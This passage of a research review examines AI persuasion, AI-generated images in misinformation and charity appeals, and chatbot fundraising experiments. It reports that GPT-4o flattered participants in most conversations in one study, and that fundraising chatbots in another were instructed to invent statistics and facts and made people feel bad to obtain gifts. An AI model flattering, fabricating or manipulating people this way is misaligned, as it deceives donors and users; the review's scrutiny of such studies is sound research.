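Quadras and colleagues measured perceived persuasiveness, meaning how persuasive people judged the arguments to be. This can differ from actual persuasion, which is a change in what people believe or do. For example, a woman might rate an argument for banning cars from the city centre 9 out of 10, though her support for the ban is 95 out of 100 both before and after she reads it. Her neighbour might rate the same argument 3 out of 10, though his support rises from 10 to 20. Judging by the ratings, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the argument persuaded her and not him.

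Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found a similar mismatch in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in Britain to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most participants then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own opinions. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model defended that position, but only 0.38 points towards "too far" when it defended the opposite position. Yet participants rated the model about equally persuasive in both cases.

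Frantzi and colleagues also had another AI model judge whether GPT-4o had flattered participants or avoided challenging them. When it had, participants found the conversation more persuasive and pleasant, but their opinions changed no more than other participants' did. The comparison is fairly weak because GPT-4o behaved this way in about nine out of ten conversations, and the researchers did not assign the flattery at random.

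People can also be affected by a message they do not find credible. *Beyond Credibility* describes an experiment in which 802 people saw a false message from a politician. The message was a deepfake (a video altered with machine learning), a cruder edit or real footage in a false context. Participants did not find the deepfake or the crude edit very credible, but both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their opinion of the politician. The experiment would have missed these effects if it had measured only credibility.

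Ratings can change along with persuasive effects, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made AI models write as briefly and slowly as people do. Participants' ratings of the models' arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100, and the models' effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points. Researchers would still have to measure both in a new experiment to know whether they move together there. The gains that Quadras and colleagues found don't show that anyone changed their mind, but they are a good reason to measure people's opinions before and after they see the pictures.

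### Belief in false pictures

A picture might make a false story more believable by seeming to prove it. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) tested this in December 2023 with 982 Americans and two invented news stories. In one, a missile had struck flight MH370, the airliner that vanished in 2014. In the other, the presidents of Russia and Ukraine had agreed on a peace deal. Participants saw the stories as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real video taken out of context.

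The medium made no difference to how credible people found the MH370 story. People found the Ukraine story more credible, and were more willing to engage with it, when they saw the real video than when they read the text. The video had a smaller advantage over the AI image, which rarely did better than text. Participants' emotional reactions did not differ between text, image and video for either story, which counts against the idea that pictures automatically provoke stronger emotions than words. Fact-checks reduced belief about equally in all three media.

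The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect of the AI images. Hameleers and van der Meer divided participants into nine groups of about 109 people each. Comparing two groups of that size will often fail to detect a difference smaller than about d = 0.4. Image generators have also improved since 2023, so newer images could have a larger effect if people are more likely to believe realistic pictures.

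There is some evidence that people believe false headlines more when the AI-generated pictures shown with them look more realistic. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true headlines with real ones. Participants rated how realistic each picture was, how much evidence it gave for the headline and, later, how much they believed the headline, all from 0 to 10. For false headlines, belief was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence.

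These figures compare some pictures with others. They can't show that adding a picture increased belief, because every headline had one when participants first judged it. Guo and colleagues also didn't vary realism while keeping the scene the same. A picture of an ordinary event may look more realistic than a picture of a bizarre one, and its headline may be easier to believe because the event is ordinary. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the headline alone, with a more realistic picture, and with a less realistic picture of the same scene.

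Guo and colleagues also showed the headlines and pictures to 150 other people who had not rated the pictures first. This group believed the false headlines slightly more (an average of 4.41, compared with 4.14) and the true headlines about equally. Examining a picture closely may make people more sceptical of a false story, much as deliberate thought reduced gifts to Rokia, but the difference was small and the two groups came from separate experiments. Telling people that a headline was false had a far larger effect. It reduced average belief from 4.14 to 2.13, and the realism of the picture then no longer affected belief.

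Outside experiments, many people respond to AI-generated pictures as if they showed real people. Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest collected 146 such pictures and 8,922 comments from Facebook pages, as Setionago (2026) reports in *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive*. More than a fifth of the comments were birthday wishes, and others offered sympathy or blessings. But some commenters may have been joking, and people who saw through a picture may not have commented. The comments can't show what share of viewers believed the pictures or whether anyone's views changed.

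### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice

In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could change political opinions by speaking. More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states where the Senate race was not close. Some listened to a recorded clip in the model's voice or a human voice, and others talked with the model or a person. OpenAI then measured the change in their hypothetical party preferences.

The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. These ratios don't show how large the effects were. The 65% could mean that talking to a person moved preferences by 4 points and talking to GPT-4o moved them by 2.6, or that the shifts were 0.4 and 0.26 points. OpenAI found that the effect after a week was 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, so little seems to have lasted. At the end of the follow-up, participants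 heard clips supporting the other side, to limit any remaining influence.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as just inside medium risk. These ratings don't show that the text was more persuasive, because the two tests measured different outcomes and used different human comparisons. In the text test, OpenAI measured opinions on selected political topics and compared the model's text with articles by professional writers.

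The 2024 result is out of date as a comparison of AI with people, at least for text. Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 text conversations in which newer AI models competed with several kinds of human persuader. The models moved attitudes 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers. In percentage terms, as OpenAI reported its result, the AI effect was about 155% of the debaters' and 275% of the online workers'. When participants could donate some of a £1 bonus, an AI model raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers.

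The effects of text conversations have also lasted longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, typically ten months later, the effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. Voice may not be the cause of the faster fading in OpenAI's test, since party preferences may be harder to change permanently than opinions on a single policy.

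Speech may reduce AI's advantage, because Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of that advantage to the amount of information AI can deliver. Their models wrote 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An unrestricted model wrote about 1,900 words over the six or seven replies in a conversation. The spoken conversations that Frantzi and colleagues recorded contained only about 1,310 words, including the participants' own.

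Nobody has yet repeated the contest with the debaters speaking aloud. Hackenburg and colleagues list speech and video among the next things to test. They note that a person's rapport and standing may matter more in those formats, although recent studies of political messages have found only a small benefit from video.

### Talking to a voice or a face

Frantzi and colleagues showed that a spoken AI conversation can change opinions, even when the model isn't instructed to persuade, but they had no text group for comparison. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes an audio group of only 24 people, whose opinions changed more than those of a control group. These people could read the transcript on screen as they talked, so the voice may have added nothing.

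A fair test of a talking avatar also has to compare it with a text chatbot rather than a written message, because conversation itself makes a difference to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a text chat than through a 200-word written message.

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared animated avatars with a text chatbot in a study of 576 Americans. Participants talked about sustainable shopping with one of four avatars, typed to the chatbot about it, or had no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. The avatars and the chatbot all drew on the same set of facts. Before and after, participants chose between more and less heavily packaged versions of four products, though they didn't buy anything.

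The cleanest comparison is between the avatar of an unnamed woman and the chatbot, since neither had a special identity or persuasive strategy. People who talked to the woman made 0.40 more sustainable choices, out of four, than people who used the chatbot (95% interval 0.10 to 0.67). For the other three avatars, the difference from the chatbot was 0.50 to 0.60. People who used the chatbot made no more sustainable choices than people who had no conversation.

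This is the clearest advantage for a richer medium in any of these experiments, but it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the avatar's face, her voice, or participants speaking to her instead of typing. The chatbot was also a weak comparison because it kept its turns short and gave most figures only when asked, while the models that beat the debaters packed their replies with facts.

The avatars did not increase donations. Participants could pledge part of a study bonus to a climate cause, and the average share they pledged after a conversation was between 2.3 percentage points lower and 1.4 points higher than in the group with no conversation. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 95 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

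The whale spoke in the first person about changes to its Arctic home, which makes it the experiment's closest equivalent to a victim in a charity appeal. It raised participants' environmental attitudes by 0.31 points more than the unnamed woman did, on a seven-point scale. The two differed in script as well as appearance, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the picture. About two months later, 287 participants returned, and only the whale's group still made reliably more sustainable choices than the group with no conversation. Some of the whale's group had talked to it again in the meantime, so this doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months.

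## AI-generated pictures of people in need in charity appeals

A charity that prints a picture of a hungry child hopes it will upset readers enough to make them give. The larger experiments on the identified-victim effect cast doubt on whether even real photographs do this. AI-generated pictures raise the further questions of whether they stir emotion as strongly as photographs and whether people still respond once they know the child doesn't exist.

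### Emotional reactions to AI pictures

Psychologists often use standard sets of photographs to make people in experiments feel afraid, amused or sad. Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, tested whether AI pictures work equally well. The 46 researchers had GPT-4o describe photographs that had produced strong reactions in earlier studies. They gave the descriptions to image generators such as Midjourney, corrected faults such as misshapen hands, and selected 20 pictures for each of 12 emotions. They also added some ideas of their own and later made versions for different cultures, sexes and ages. Across six studies, 2,470 people from 58 countries rated 847 AI pictures.

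Only the first study compared AI pictures with photographs. Its 589 participants each saw 12 photographs and 12 AI pictures based on descriptions of photographs, for four seconds each. After each picture, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt various emotions. The table shows the average rating for the emotion the researchers intended each picture to produce.

| Intended emotion | AI pictures | Photographs | 95% interval for the difference |
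|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 together | 4.75 | 4.67 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Amusement | 5.08 | 4.53 | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| Nurturant love | 4.70 | 4.39 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
| Fear | 4.76 | 4.66 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| Sadness | 4.96 | 5.17 | −0.38 to −0.03 |
| Anger | 4.80 | 5.06 | −0.48 to −0.05 |
| Disgust | 5.10 | 5.39 | −0.48 to −0.08 |

The emotions that matter most for charity appeals are probably sadness and nurturant love, which is roughly the tenderness people feel towards someone who needs care. The AI pictures produced slightly less sadness and slightly more tenderness than the photographs. The sadness ratings differed by only about 0.2 points. Behnke and colleagues estimated from side-by-side comparisons that people need a difference of about 0.33 points to notice it. Even the 0.2-point gap is uncertain, because the study used only about eight photographs per emotion, and a few unusually sad ones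 could account for it.

Behnke and colleagues think safety filters, not the generators' abilities, limited the negative pictures. In their early attempts, the filters blocked gore but also fairly moderate scenes, such as street fights. Newer and less restrictive models could produce such scenes, so the gap in sadness may already have closed. The generators also made nearly everyone attractive, which is a drawback when the person should look ill or hungry.

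Tailoring the pictures to the viewer made little difference. When the people and setting matched the participant's part of the world, the intended emotion was 0.09 points stronger on average. Changing the sex or age of the person in the picture had no clear effect. Redrawing the child in a flood appeal to look like the reader's neighbours would therefore add very little emotion, at least with this kind of broad regional matching.

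None of these pictures came with a request for money. Moche and colleagues found with the kindergarten children that an appeal can make people more distressed without making them more willing to give, so the ratings show only that AI pictures can produce the feelings fundraisers want.

### Charity Right's adverts

Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals in countries such as Sudan and Pakistan, tried AI images in real adverts during Ramadan in 2023. It has published the results of its Reddit test, and a separate account describes a test on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

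*Charity Right* (Abbas, 2025), a case study for fundraisers, describes the Meta test. One advert used a photograph of a girl in Sudan taken by the charity's team. The other used a Midjourney picture of the same scene, generated from prompts based on the photograph. The text, targeting and budget were the same. Across all the images in the test, AI pictures and photographs raised "almost identical" revenue.

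Abbas does not report how much money that was, how many people saw the adverts, how many gave, or how far the totals might have differed by chance. Suppose each advert brought in 100 gifts averaging £50, for a total of £5,000, and that the standard deviation of the gifts was also £50. The 95% interval for the difference between the two totals would be about £2,000 either way. Even if one picture were a third better than the other, equal totals would not be very surprising. With 10,000 gifts per advert, the interval would shrink to about 4% of the total either way, and equal revenue would be good evidence that the adverts worked about equally well.

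Abbas also does not explain how Meta divided the audience between the adverts. Advertising platforms often use predictions of who will respond to decide which users see an advert, so the two pictures may have reached different kinds of people. The AI images also received considerably more impressions (appearances on a screen). If, for example, an AI picture with 140,000 impressions and a photograph with 100,000 each raised £5,000, the AI picture would have raised 3.6p per impression and the photograph 5p. The extra impressions are puzzling because Abbas also reports equal budgets and very similar costs per thousand impressions, which should have bought roughly equal numbers.

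The test had no advert without a picture, so it does not show whether the photograph of the real girl or the AI version increased donations. The failed replications make it a serious possibility that neither did, in which case the two adverts would still have raised about the same amount. The result gives some support to using an AI picture in place of this photograph. It does not show that a model can come up with an effective picture by itself, because the AI version copied a scene that a photographer had already chosen.

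Charity Right's *AI vs Team* (2023) reports the Reddit test, which measured clicks instead of donations. The AI images received 723 clicks from 486,901 impressions, and the photographs received 815 clicks from 342,247. The charity gives the click rates as 0.21% and 0.24%, but the rate for the AI images should be 0.15%. The charity probably divided the AI images' clicks by the photographs' impressions, which gives 0.21%. The photographs had the higher click rate with either figure.

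Even so, other differences between the real and AI images may have affected the Reddit test's results. Charity Right gave the AI children expressions that suited the adverts' text, which its photographers could not ask of real children. That may have helped the AI images, since Genevsky and colleagues found that people give more when face and text match. The charity also deliberately left some visible mistakes in the AI images to see whether Reddit users would react, which may have made those images less effective.

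### Telling people that the picture is artificial

*Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, 2023) reports three experiments with AI-generated faces of children. In the first, people were less willing to donate when they knew that a face was false or AI-generated. The analysis suggests that this knowledge reduced empathy, and that people with less empathy expected to feel less guilty if they gave nothing. People with less empathy also perceived the child's emotion differently.

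This explanation is plausible, since it is hard to feel guilty about neglecting a child who doesn't exist. But the analysis, like Dickert and colleagues' work on mental images, can't establish causation, because people who were unwilling to give for some other reason may also have reported less empathy. The experiments also measured intentions to donate rather than actual donations.

The second experiment examined charities' reasons for using artificial faces and found that charities can benefit from displaying an ethical reason prominently. According to New Neuromarketing, a website that summarises marketing research, the most successful label read "AI-generated image. Help us protect children's privacy", but people were still less willing to donate than when they saw real photographs. In the third experiment, people accepted AI images in extraordinary circumstances, such as an emergency,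 where the images were likely to do about as well as real ones.

Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, showed 226 Americans a charity advert with an AI-generated picture of someone who would benefit from donations. Half saw a label saying that AI had generated the advert. The label reduced the advert's average credibility rating from 4.19 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale and also worsened people's opinion of it.

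In a later experiment, Baek and colleagues showed 180 people an appeal from the wildlife charity WWF, again with an AI-generated picture. The label credited the picture to artificial intelligence for half of them and to a professional wildlife photographer for the rest. Participants then chose how much of a $2 bonus they would donate if the researchers picked them to receive one. They offered $1.20 on average with the AI label and $1.61 with the photographer label. Lower credibility statistically accounted for the whole difference.

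The 41-cent gap may overstate the AI label's effect. The photographer label was false and may have raised donations by suggesting skill and effort, so the AI label may have cost the charity less than 41 cents, or nothing. The experiment had no unlabelled version for comparison. Participants also rated the advert's credibility just before they chose an amount, which probably drew attention to the label.

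The published figures also contain an error. Baek and colleagues report standard deviations of $1.32 and $1.35, but gifts between $0 and $2 can't vary that much. With an average of $1.20, the standard deviation can be at most about 98 cents, which happens when 60% of people give $2 and 40% give nothing. The direction of the result may well be right, but its size and statistical significance need checking against the original data.

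### Who knew what

Charity Right and the labelling experiments tested different things, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Charity Right deliberately left its AI images unlabelled on Reddit, and in the Meta test it disclosed that they were AI-generated only after the campaigns had finished. Most viewers probably thought the children were real or never considered the question, whereas participants in the labelling experiments knew that the picture was artificial. Baek and colleagues showed both groups the same picture, so its appearance can't explain the differences they found. AI pictures may therefore do as well as photographs until viewers learn that they are AI-generated.

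Some Reddit users worked out that Charity Right's pictures were AI-generated. According to PetaPixel's *Charity Allegedly Uses AI Images in Advertisements* (2023), they noticed a child with different-coloured eyes, a girl with a moustache and a hand with a missing finger. One user asked how anyone could trust the charity to feed hungry children if it could not even photograph one. Charity Right reported that only a minority of commenters spotted the deliberate mistakes, but that many others suspected fraud because they expected a label. Behnke and colleagues saw image quality improve noticeably between April 2024 and August 2025, so viewers now have fewer visible mistakes to look for and depend more on labels.

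If people give less once they know that a child in a picture is AI-generated, then an unlabelled picture raises some of its money because donors wrongly believe the child is real. This would fit El-Sayed and colleagues' description of manipulation as influence that misrepresents information. It also suggests that donors care about the difference, which makes it harder for a charity to dismiss it as a technicality.

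Besides correcting a false belief, an AI label may make people think less of the charity or bring out a general dislike of AI. Baek and colleagues' wildlife experiments suggest this, since the label reduced credibility even though the picture showed no person in need. In one experiment with 360 people, credibility fell by about 1.4 points among participants who saw AI as machine-like and 0.6 points among those who saw it as more human-like. If the label only told people that the photograph wasn't real, their view of AI should have mattered less.

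An experimenter could separate these effects by putting the same AI label on a real photograph. If donations fell as much as they did for an AI-generated picture, the label itself would be putting people off. The experimenter would have to tell participants afterwards that the photograph was real.

### Comments and opinion polls

In 2026 the University of East Anglia published *Artificial Authenticity*, a report on 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization. Nearly 70% looked like photographs. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, many showing children.

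The researchers also analysed more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of these, 141 were about the ethics of AI or whether the images were authentic, 122 criticised the images' technical or visual quality, and only 80 discussed the humanitarian issue. The report warns that AI images can draw discussion away from the cause. WWF Denmark used AI images in a campaign promoting sustainability, and commenters attacked it for using an energy-intensive technology.

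These counts are hard to interpret without a similar set of comments on real photographs, where people might also often ignore the cause and argue about overheads or whether aid works. Like the Facebook comments that Miskolczi collected, the counts leave out everyone who looked and wrote nothing, including people who gave, so they can't show whether the images reduced donations.

The report found that 85% of the images had suitable labels and that labelling did not prevent a backlash. The figure may be high partly because a convincing unlabelled picture could pass for a photograph and never enter the sample. A survey of 116 British charity professionals found that 19 of their organisations were using AI images and another 18 had tried them and stopped (Bracegirdle, 2026, *New research and free guidelines for fundraisers using AI-generated imagery*). More than half of those using them did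 not label them, according to IBT's article on the same survey, *Charities are using AI images. Most of them haven't told anyone*. The sample of 19 users is small, but it suggests that unlabelled images are more common than the university's collection implies.

British charities may have to label AI-generated images. Bracegirdle points out that the Fundraising Regulator's code already forbids misleading portrayals of the people a charity helps, and expects the principle to cover unlabelled AI images. Much of the public would probably also want labels. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,097 people in the UK, published by the polling company YouGov in November 2026. It found that 69% opposed charities using AI to create fictional stories or images of the types of people they help, while 12% found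 this acceptable.

People seem to object to the fiction as well as to the AI. When YouGov asked about AI-written stories based on real people's experiences and checked by a person, 44% found them unacceptable and 31% acceptable. This question differed from the earlier one in other ways, though, since it mentioned checking and did not mention images. AI-personalised requests for donations were also unpopular, with 59% opposed in YouGov's *Bots for good*.

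Disapproval in a poll doesn't show what people would do when they see an appeal. In a donor survey that Give.org's *Wise Giving Wednesday* describes, 55% said an appeal with AI images would discourage them from giving if they knew no staff member had checked it for accuracy, but few appeals would disclose that. People who oppose AI images may also give in response to one because they don't realise it is AI-generated, as some of Charity Right's donors may have done, and a poll can't detect this.

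### Privacy and stereotypes

A serious argument charities have for using artificial pictures is that a real photograph can harm the person in it. A hungry child may be too young to consent to a photograph, and can't easily take it back once it is online. Charity Right cited the children's dignity and identity as reasons for its test, along with the cost of photography and the risks to staff who travel to take the pictures. A commenter on the PetaPixel article who claimed to work for another charity said the charity had used Midjourney for a poster because the children it helped were too vulnerable to show.

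The argument for AI images is strongest when being recognised could put someone in danger. Bond's *Artificial authenticity*, a summary of the university's report for British development charities, accepts that AI images can make ethical sense for survivors of conflict, abuse or displacement, because being photographed might traumatise them again. In 2023 the Dutch arm of Plan International released a video campaign against child marriage with AI-generated images of a pregnant teenager and a girl with a black eye, according to *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*, a *Guardian* article reposted by e-mc2.gr. Using real girls would have exposed them as victims of abuse.

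The University of East Anglia found that many donors reject the trade-off because they want authentic evidence of the need. Their reasons aren't purely selfish, since a photograph from a flooded village is some evidence that the charity has been there, while anyone, including a fraudster, can make an artificial one. A charity could meet this concern by publishing accounts, independent reports or photographs of its work that show no faces, but a donor scrolling past an advert is unlikely to look for them.

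Protecting one child's privacy also does not prevent stereotypes about a whole group. Wilkins's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* describes AI images on stock-picture sites and in charity work that show stick-thin children in a muddy stream and white volunteers surrounded by starving Africans. Critics call such pictures "poverty porn", meaning images that exploit suffering to attract attention or money. Photographers took pictures like these long before AI, but generators can now produce many variations without anyone visiting the place or meeting the people. The stock-image company Freepik has tried to make its pictures of lawyers and chief executives more diverse, but its spokesman told *The Guardian* that it could do little if customers wanted images of a certain kind.

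Charities can protect people's identities without making an artificial photograph. Bond recommends illustrations or clearly stylised pictures, which tend to be better received, and suggests letting the communities shown help write the prompts and approve the results. Viewers are much less likely to mistake a drawing for a photograph of a real child, so the charity loses little by disclosing how it was made. However, neither the experiments on AI labels nor Charity Right's tests compared donations after a drawing with donations after a photorealistic picture, and the drawing might raise less.

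Bracegirdle, whose company makes films for charities, doesn't accept anonymity as a reason to use AI. Her company worked with the charity Staying Put and a survivor of domestic abuse on an animated film of the survivor's story. The survivor helped to choose the visual style and plan the scenes, so the film protected her identity while leaving her in control of how it portrayed her. But Staying Put uses the film mainly to reach other women in her position, so its success doesn't show whether an animation could replace a photograph in a fundraising appeal.

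## A chatbot that asks for donations with and without pictures

Charity Right's adverts and the labelling experiments gave every viewer a fixed message. A chatbot can ask people what they care about, answer their doubts and try again after a refusal, and a multimodal model could add a picture. *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this with 344 people and found that those who saw no picture offered the most money.

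### How the experiment worked

The participants lived in the EU or the UK and had all given to charity before. The researchers randomly assigned them to six groups, one for each combination of pictures (happy, distressing or none) and chatbot (optimistic or pessimistic).

Midjourney generated both pictures. The happy one showed a well-fed polar bear with two cubs playing on clean snow. The distressing one showed a starving bear and her cubs standing among rubbish on muddy, melting snow. When 50 other people rated how positive the pictures were on a nine-point scale, the happy one averaged 8.79 and the distressing one 1.65.

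The picture appeared in a pop-up window, which participants closed before the chat began. The chatbot, GPT-4o under the name Alex, then had three minutes to ask for donations to the Wildlife Horizons Foundation, an animal welfare charity that the researchers invented. It asked which charities people had supported before, explained the foundation's work and suggested other ways to help if they refused to donate. The optimistic version described a bright future for wildlife, and the pessimistic version described a bleak one.

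Both versions also had instructions to invent statistics, names and facts whenever they lacked information, which fits El-Sayed and colleagues' description of manipulation by misrepresentation. Because these instructions applied to all six groups, the experiment measures what a picture adds to an appeal whose text was already manipulative.

After the chat, participants imagined they had €10 to spare and chose how much to give the foundation. They then divided a second imaginary €10 between the foundation and their favourite charity. They rated the chatbot and their own feelings only after making both decisions.

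### Gifts, trust and empathy

The average gifts out of the first €10, worked out from the published regression, were:

| Picture | Optimistic chatbot | Pessimistic chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €6.27 | €5.27 | €5.77 |
| Happy | €5.24 | €5.12 | €5.18 |
| Distressing | €4.76 | €4.07 | €4.42 |

Genç and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the donations and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. The three picture conditions differed (χ²(2) = 8.26, p = .02). The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the pictures had no effect. In pairwise comparisons, only the no-picture and distressing-picture groups differed reliably (p = .01).

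The published standard errors imply that the distressing picture reduced gifts by about €0.40 to €2.30. For the happy picture, the 95% interval runs from about €1.50 less to €0.30 more, so the picture may have made no difference. The pictures had no significant effect on how people divided the second €10 (χ²(2) = 2.00, p > .1).

The chatbot's tone had a clearer effect on trust than on donations. People trusted the optimistic chatbot more than the pessimistic one (χ²(1) = 7.86, p = .005) and thought it more competent and less risky. They offered €5.42 on average after talking to the optimistic chatbot and €4.82 after the pessimistic one, but this difference was not statistically significant (χ²(1) = 3.10, p = .08). The pictures had no significant effect on trust.

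People who saw no picture also reported more empathy (χ²(2) = 8.12, p = .02), and again only the comparison with the distressing picture was statistically significant (p = .03). Only one of the questionnaire's five statements was about feeling sorry for animals, while the other four were about seeing things from the point of view of the charity or its organisers. Someone could pity the starving bear and still score low because the charity's tactics put them off, so the result is little evidence that the picture made people care less about animals.

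Lower empathy statistically accounted for 47 cents of the 97-cent gap in donations between people who saw a picture and people who didn't. But participants rated their empathy after choosing how much to give, so those who had just offered €8 may have described themselves as more sympathetic to justify it. The analysis can't separate this effect from empathy increasing donations.

### Why no picture did best

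A clash in emotional tone between picture and chatbot can't explain why people gave most when they saw no picture. Genevsky and colleagues found that people give more when a face and its text have the same emotional tone, so a starving bear followed by a cheerful chatbot might have put people off. But even with each matching picture, gifts averaged at least €1 less than with the same chatbot and no picture. Gifts averaged €4.66 when picture and chatbot matched and €4.94 when they clashed, though with an uncertainty of about 90 cents either way, matching might still help a little.

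Suspicion of synthetic pictures is harder to test because nobody saw a real photograph. The 50 people who rated the pictures beforehand leaned towards thinking the happy one was AI-generated but were less sure about the distressing one. If suspicion were the main cause, the happy picture should have reduced donations more, but it reduced them less. This is only weak evidence against suspicion, because the pictures' differences in how artificial they looked and in donations were not statistically significant.

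Distraction seems unlikely, since people had closed the picture before the chatbot wrote anything. Their ratings of the chatbot's competence, including how well it informed them about the charity, were also similar with and without a picture. A better test could be to check the chat logs for whether people who had seen a picture wrote less or asked fewer questions.

Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have felt the pictures were manipulative and resisted them. That would fit the research in the ERNOP note, in which sad faces made charities seem more manipulative. As some support, they point out that among people who talked to the pessimistic chatbot, those who had seen the distressing picture used fewer sad words than those who had seen no picture. People resisting an emotional appeal might well use fewer sad words, but so might people who were less absorbed in the chat. The questionnaire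 had no question about whether the picture felt manipulative, which would have been the obvious check.

They also suggest that people who saw no picture imagined the animals for themselves and felt more involved. Dickert and colleagues' experiments count against this, since people formed clearer mental images of children when given a name and photograph.

Chance remains a plausible explanation. Genç and colleagues had predicted that the happy picture would increase donations, and they explained the opposite pattern only after seeing it. They also compared the picture groups on more than a dozen outcomes. Four differed significantly, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, but the four are not independent. If a few unusually warm-hearted people ended up in the group without a picture, its donations, empathy and mood would all have risen. The researchers had measured people's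 general empathy and giving habits beforehand, so adjusting for these would be a useful check.

The experiment found no evidence that either picture increased the amount people said they would give, and the distressing one probably reduced it. This is broadly consistent with the larger experiments on photographs of children, but a drop of more than one euro out of ten would be a much larger effect than they found, and it needs to be replicated.

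### The follow-up without pictures

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, show how easily a result like this can change. They had 360 people each talk to one of eight versions of GPT-4o, which were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. As before, the charity was an invented wildlife foundation, the chat lasted three minutes and the €10 was imaginary.

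Gifts did not differ significantly between the eight chatbots (χ²(7) = 12.95, p = .07). The pessimistic ones raised slightly more (χ²(1) = 3.73, p = .05), whereas the optimistic one had raised slightly more in the earlier experiment. Two borderline results in opposite directions are what we would expect if tone makes little difference to gifts. The chatbots also differed between the experiments. The new ones wrote much shorter replies, and some of the pessimistic ones were told never to mention hope. *The Bots of Persuasion* discusses the two results as an apparent contradiction because it describes the earlier experiment as having found that optimism increased giving.

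The experiment was a better test of optimism than of authority. When 193 other people tried to identify the chatbots' styles, they recognised optimism or pessimism 89% of the time but authority or submission only 59% of the time. Authority may have had no effect on donations just because people didn't notice it.

Pessimistic chatbots worsened people's mood by an estimated 1.85 points on a nine-point scale (p < .0001). People also found them less trustworthy and less competent, but did not donate less. The researchers propose the term "affective dark pattern" for a chatbot that gets people to comply by making them feel bad. They suggest that people may donate to relieve a bad mood, though they did not test this directly.

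In their data, people in a better mood gave more, by about 52 cents per point of mood, which seems to suggest the opposite. But participants again rated their mood after deciding, so a generous choice could have cheered them up. Asking about mood before the donation would avoid this problem but create another, since Moche and colleagues found that people gave more when they rated their emotions first. An experimenter could ask half the participants before and half after.

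### Who tells the story

In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025), Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and colleagues at Renmin University of China varied who seemed to be asking for donations, using written appeals rather than conversations. In the first of three experiments, 345 people read an appeal about a seriously ill girl. It seemed to come from either an AI or a human fundraiser, and told her story in either the first person ("I") or the third ("she"). Each reader had 100 tokens to keep or donate, which the researchers later converted into real money.

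Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* reports that donations to the AI fundraiser averaged 69.8 tokens when the story was in the first person and 44.8 when it was in the third. Donations to the human fundraiser averaged 50.2 tokens in the first person and 74.7 in the third. Talhelm had expected a first-person story from an AI to seem strange.

In the second experiment, 355 people learned about a student who had lost both parents in a car accident. This time the researchers measured empathic concern (sympathy for someone who is suffering). It accounted for the pattern in how much people were willing to give, while the fundraiser's credibility did not. Again, this doesn't establish that sympathy caused the giving. In the third experiment, with 663 people, the pattern disappeared when the appeal described an anonymous group instead of a named person.

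The effect in the first experiment is surprisingly large. If the four groups were about equal in size, switching the AI's story from "she" to "I" raised donations by about one standard deviation. The average effect Lee and Feeley found for identifying a victim was about a tenth of that. The history of the Rokia experiment is a good reason to wait for an independent replication.

The experiments also complicate the evidence on disclosure. All the participants knew when an appeal came from AI, and Chicago Booth reports that AI messages designed to pass as human did worse. But Marquette University's *How AI can help and hurt when people fundraise* (2024) describes research on medical fundraising in which donations fell by 22.5% when people learned that AI was involved. The results may be compatible, because the penalty for AI could depend on how it tells the story. Talhelm and colleagues found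 that an AI fundraiser raised 40% less than a human with third-person stories but 39% more with first-person stories.

Participants also thought the human fundraisers were more manipulative than the AI ones, even when the appeals were identical. If this finding holds, people may be less wary of an emotional appeal they know comes from a machine. A caption in a child's voice might then be more effective from a chatbot than from a charity worker, but none of these experiments paired the voices with pictures.

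### What a conversation adds

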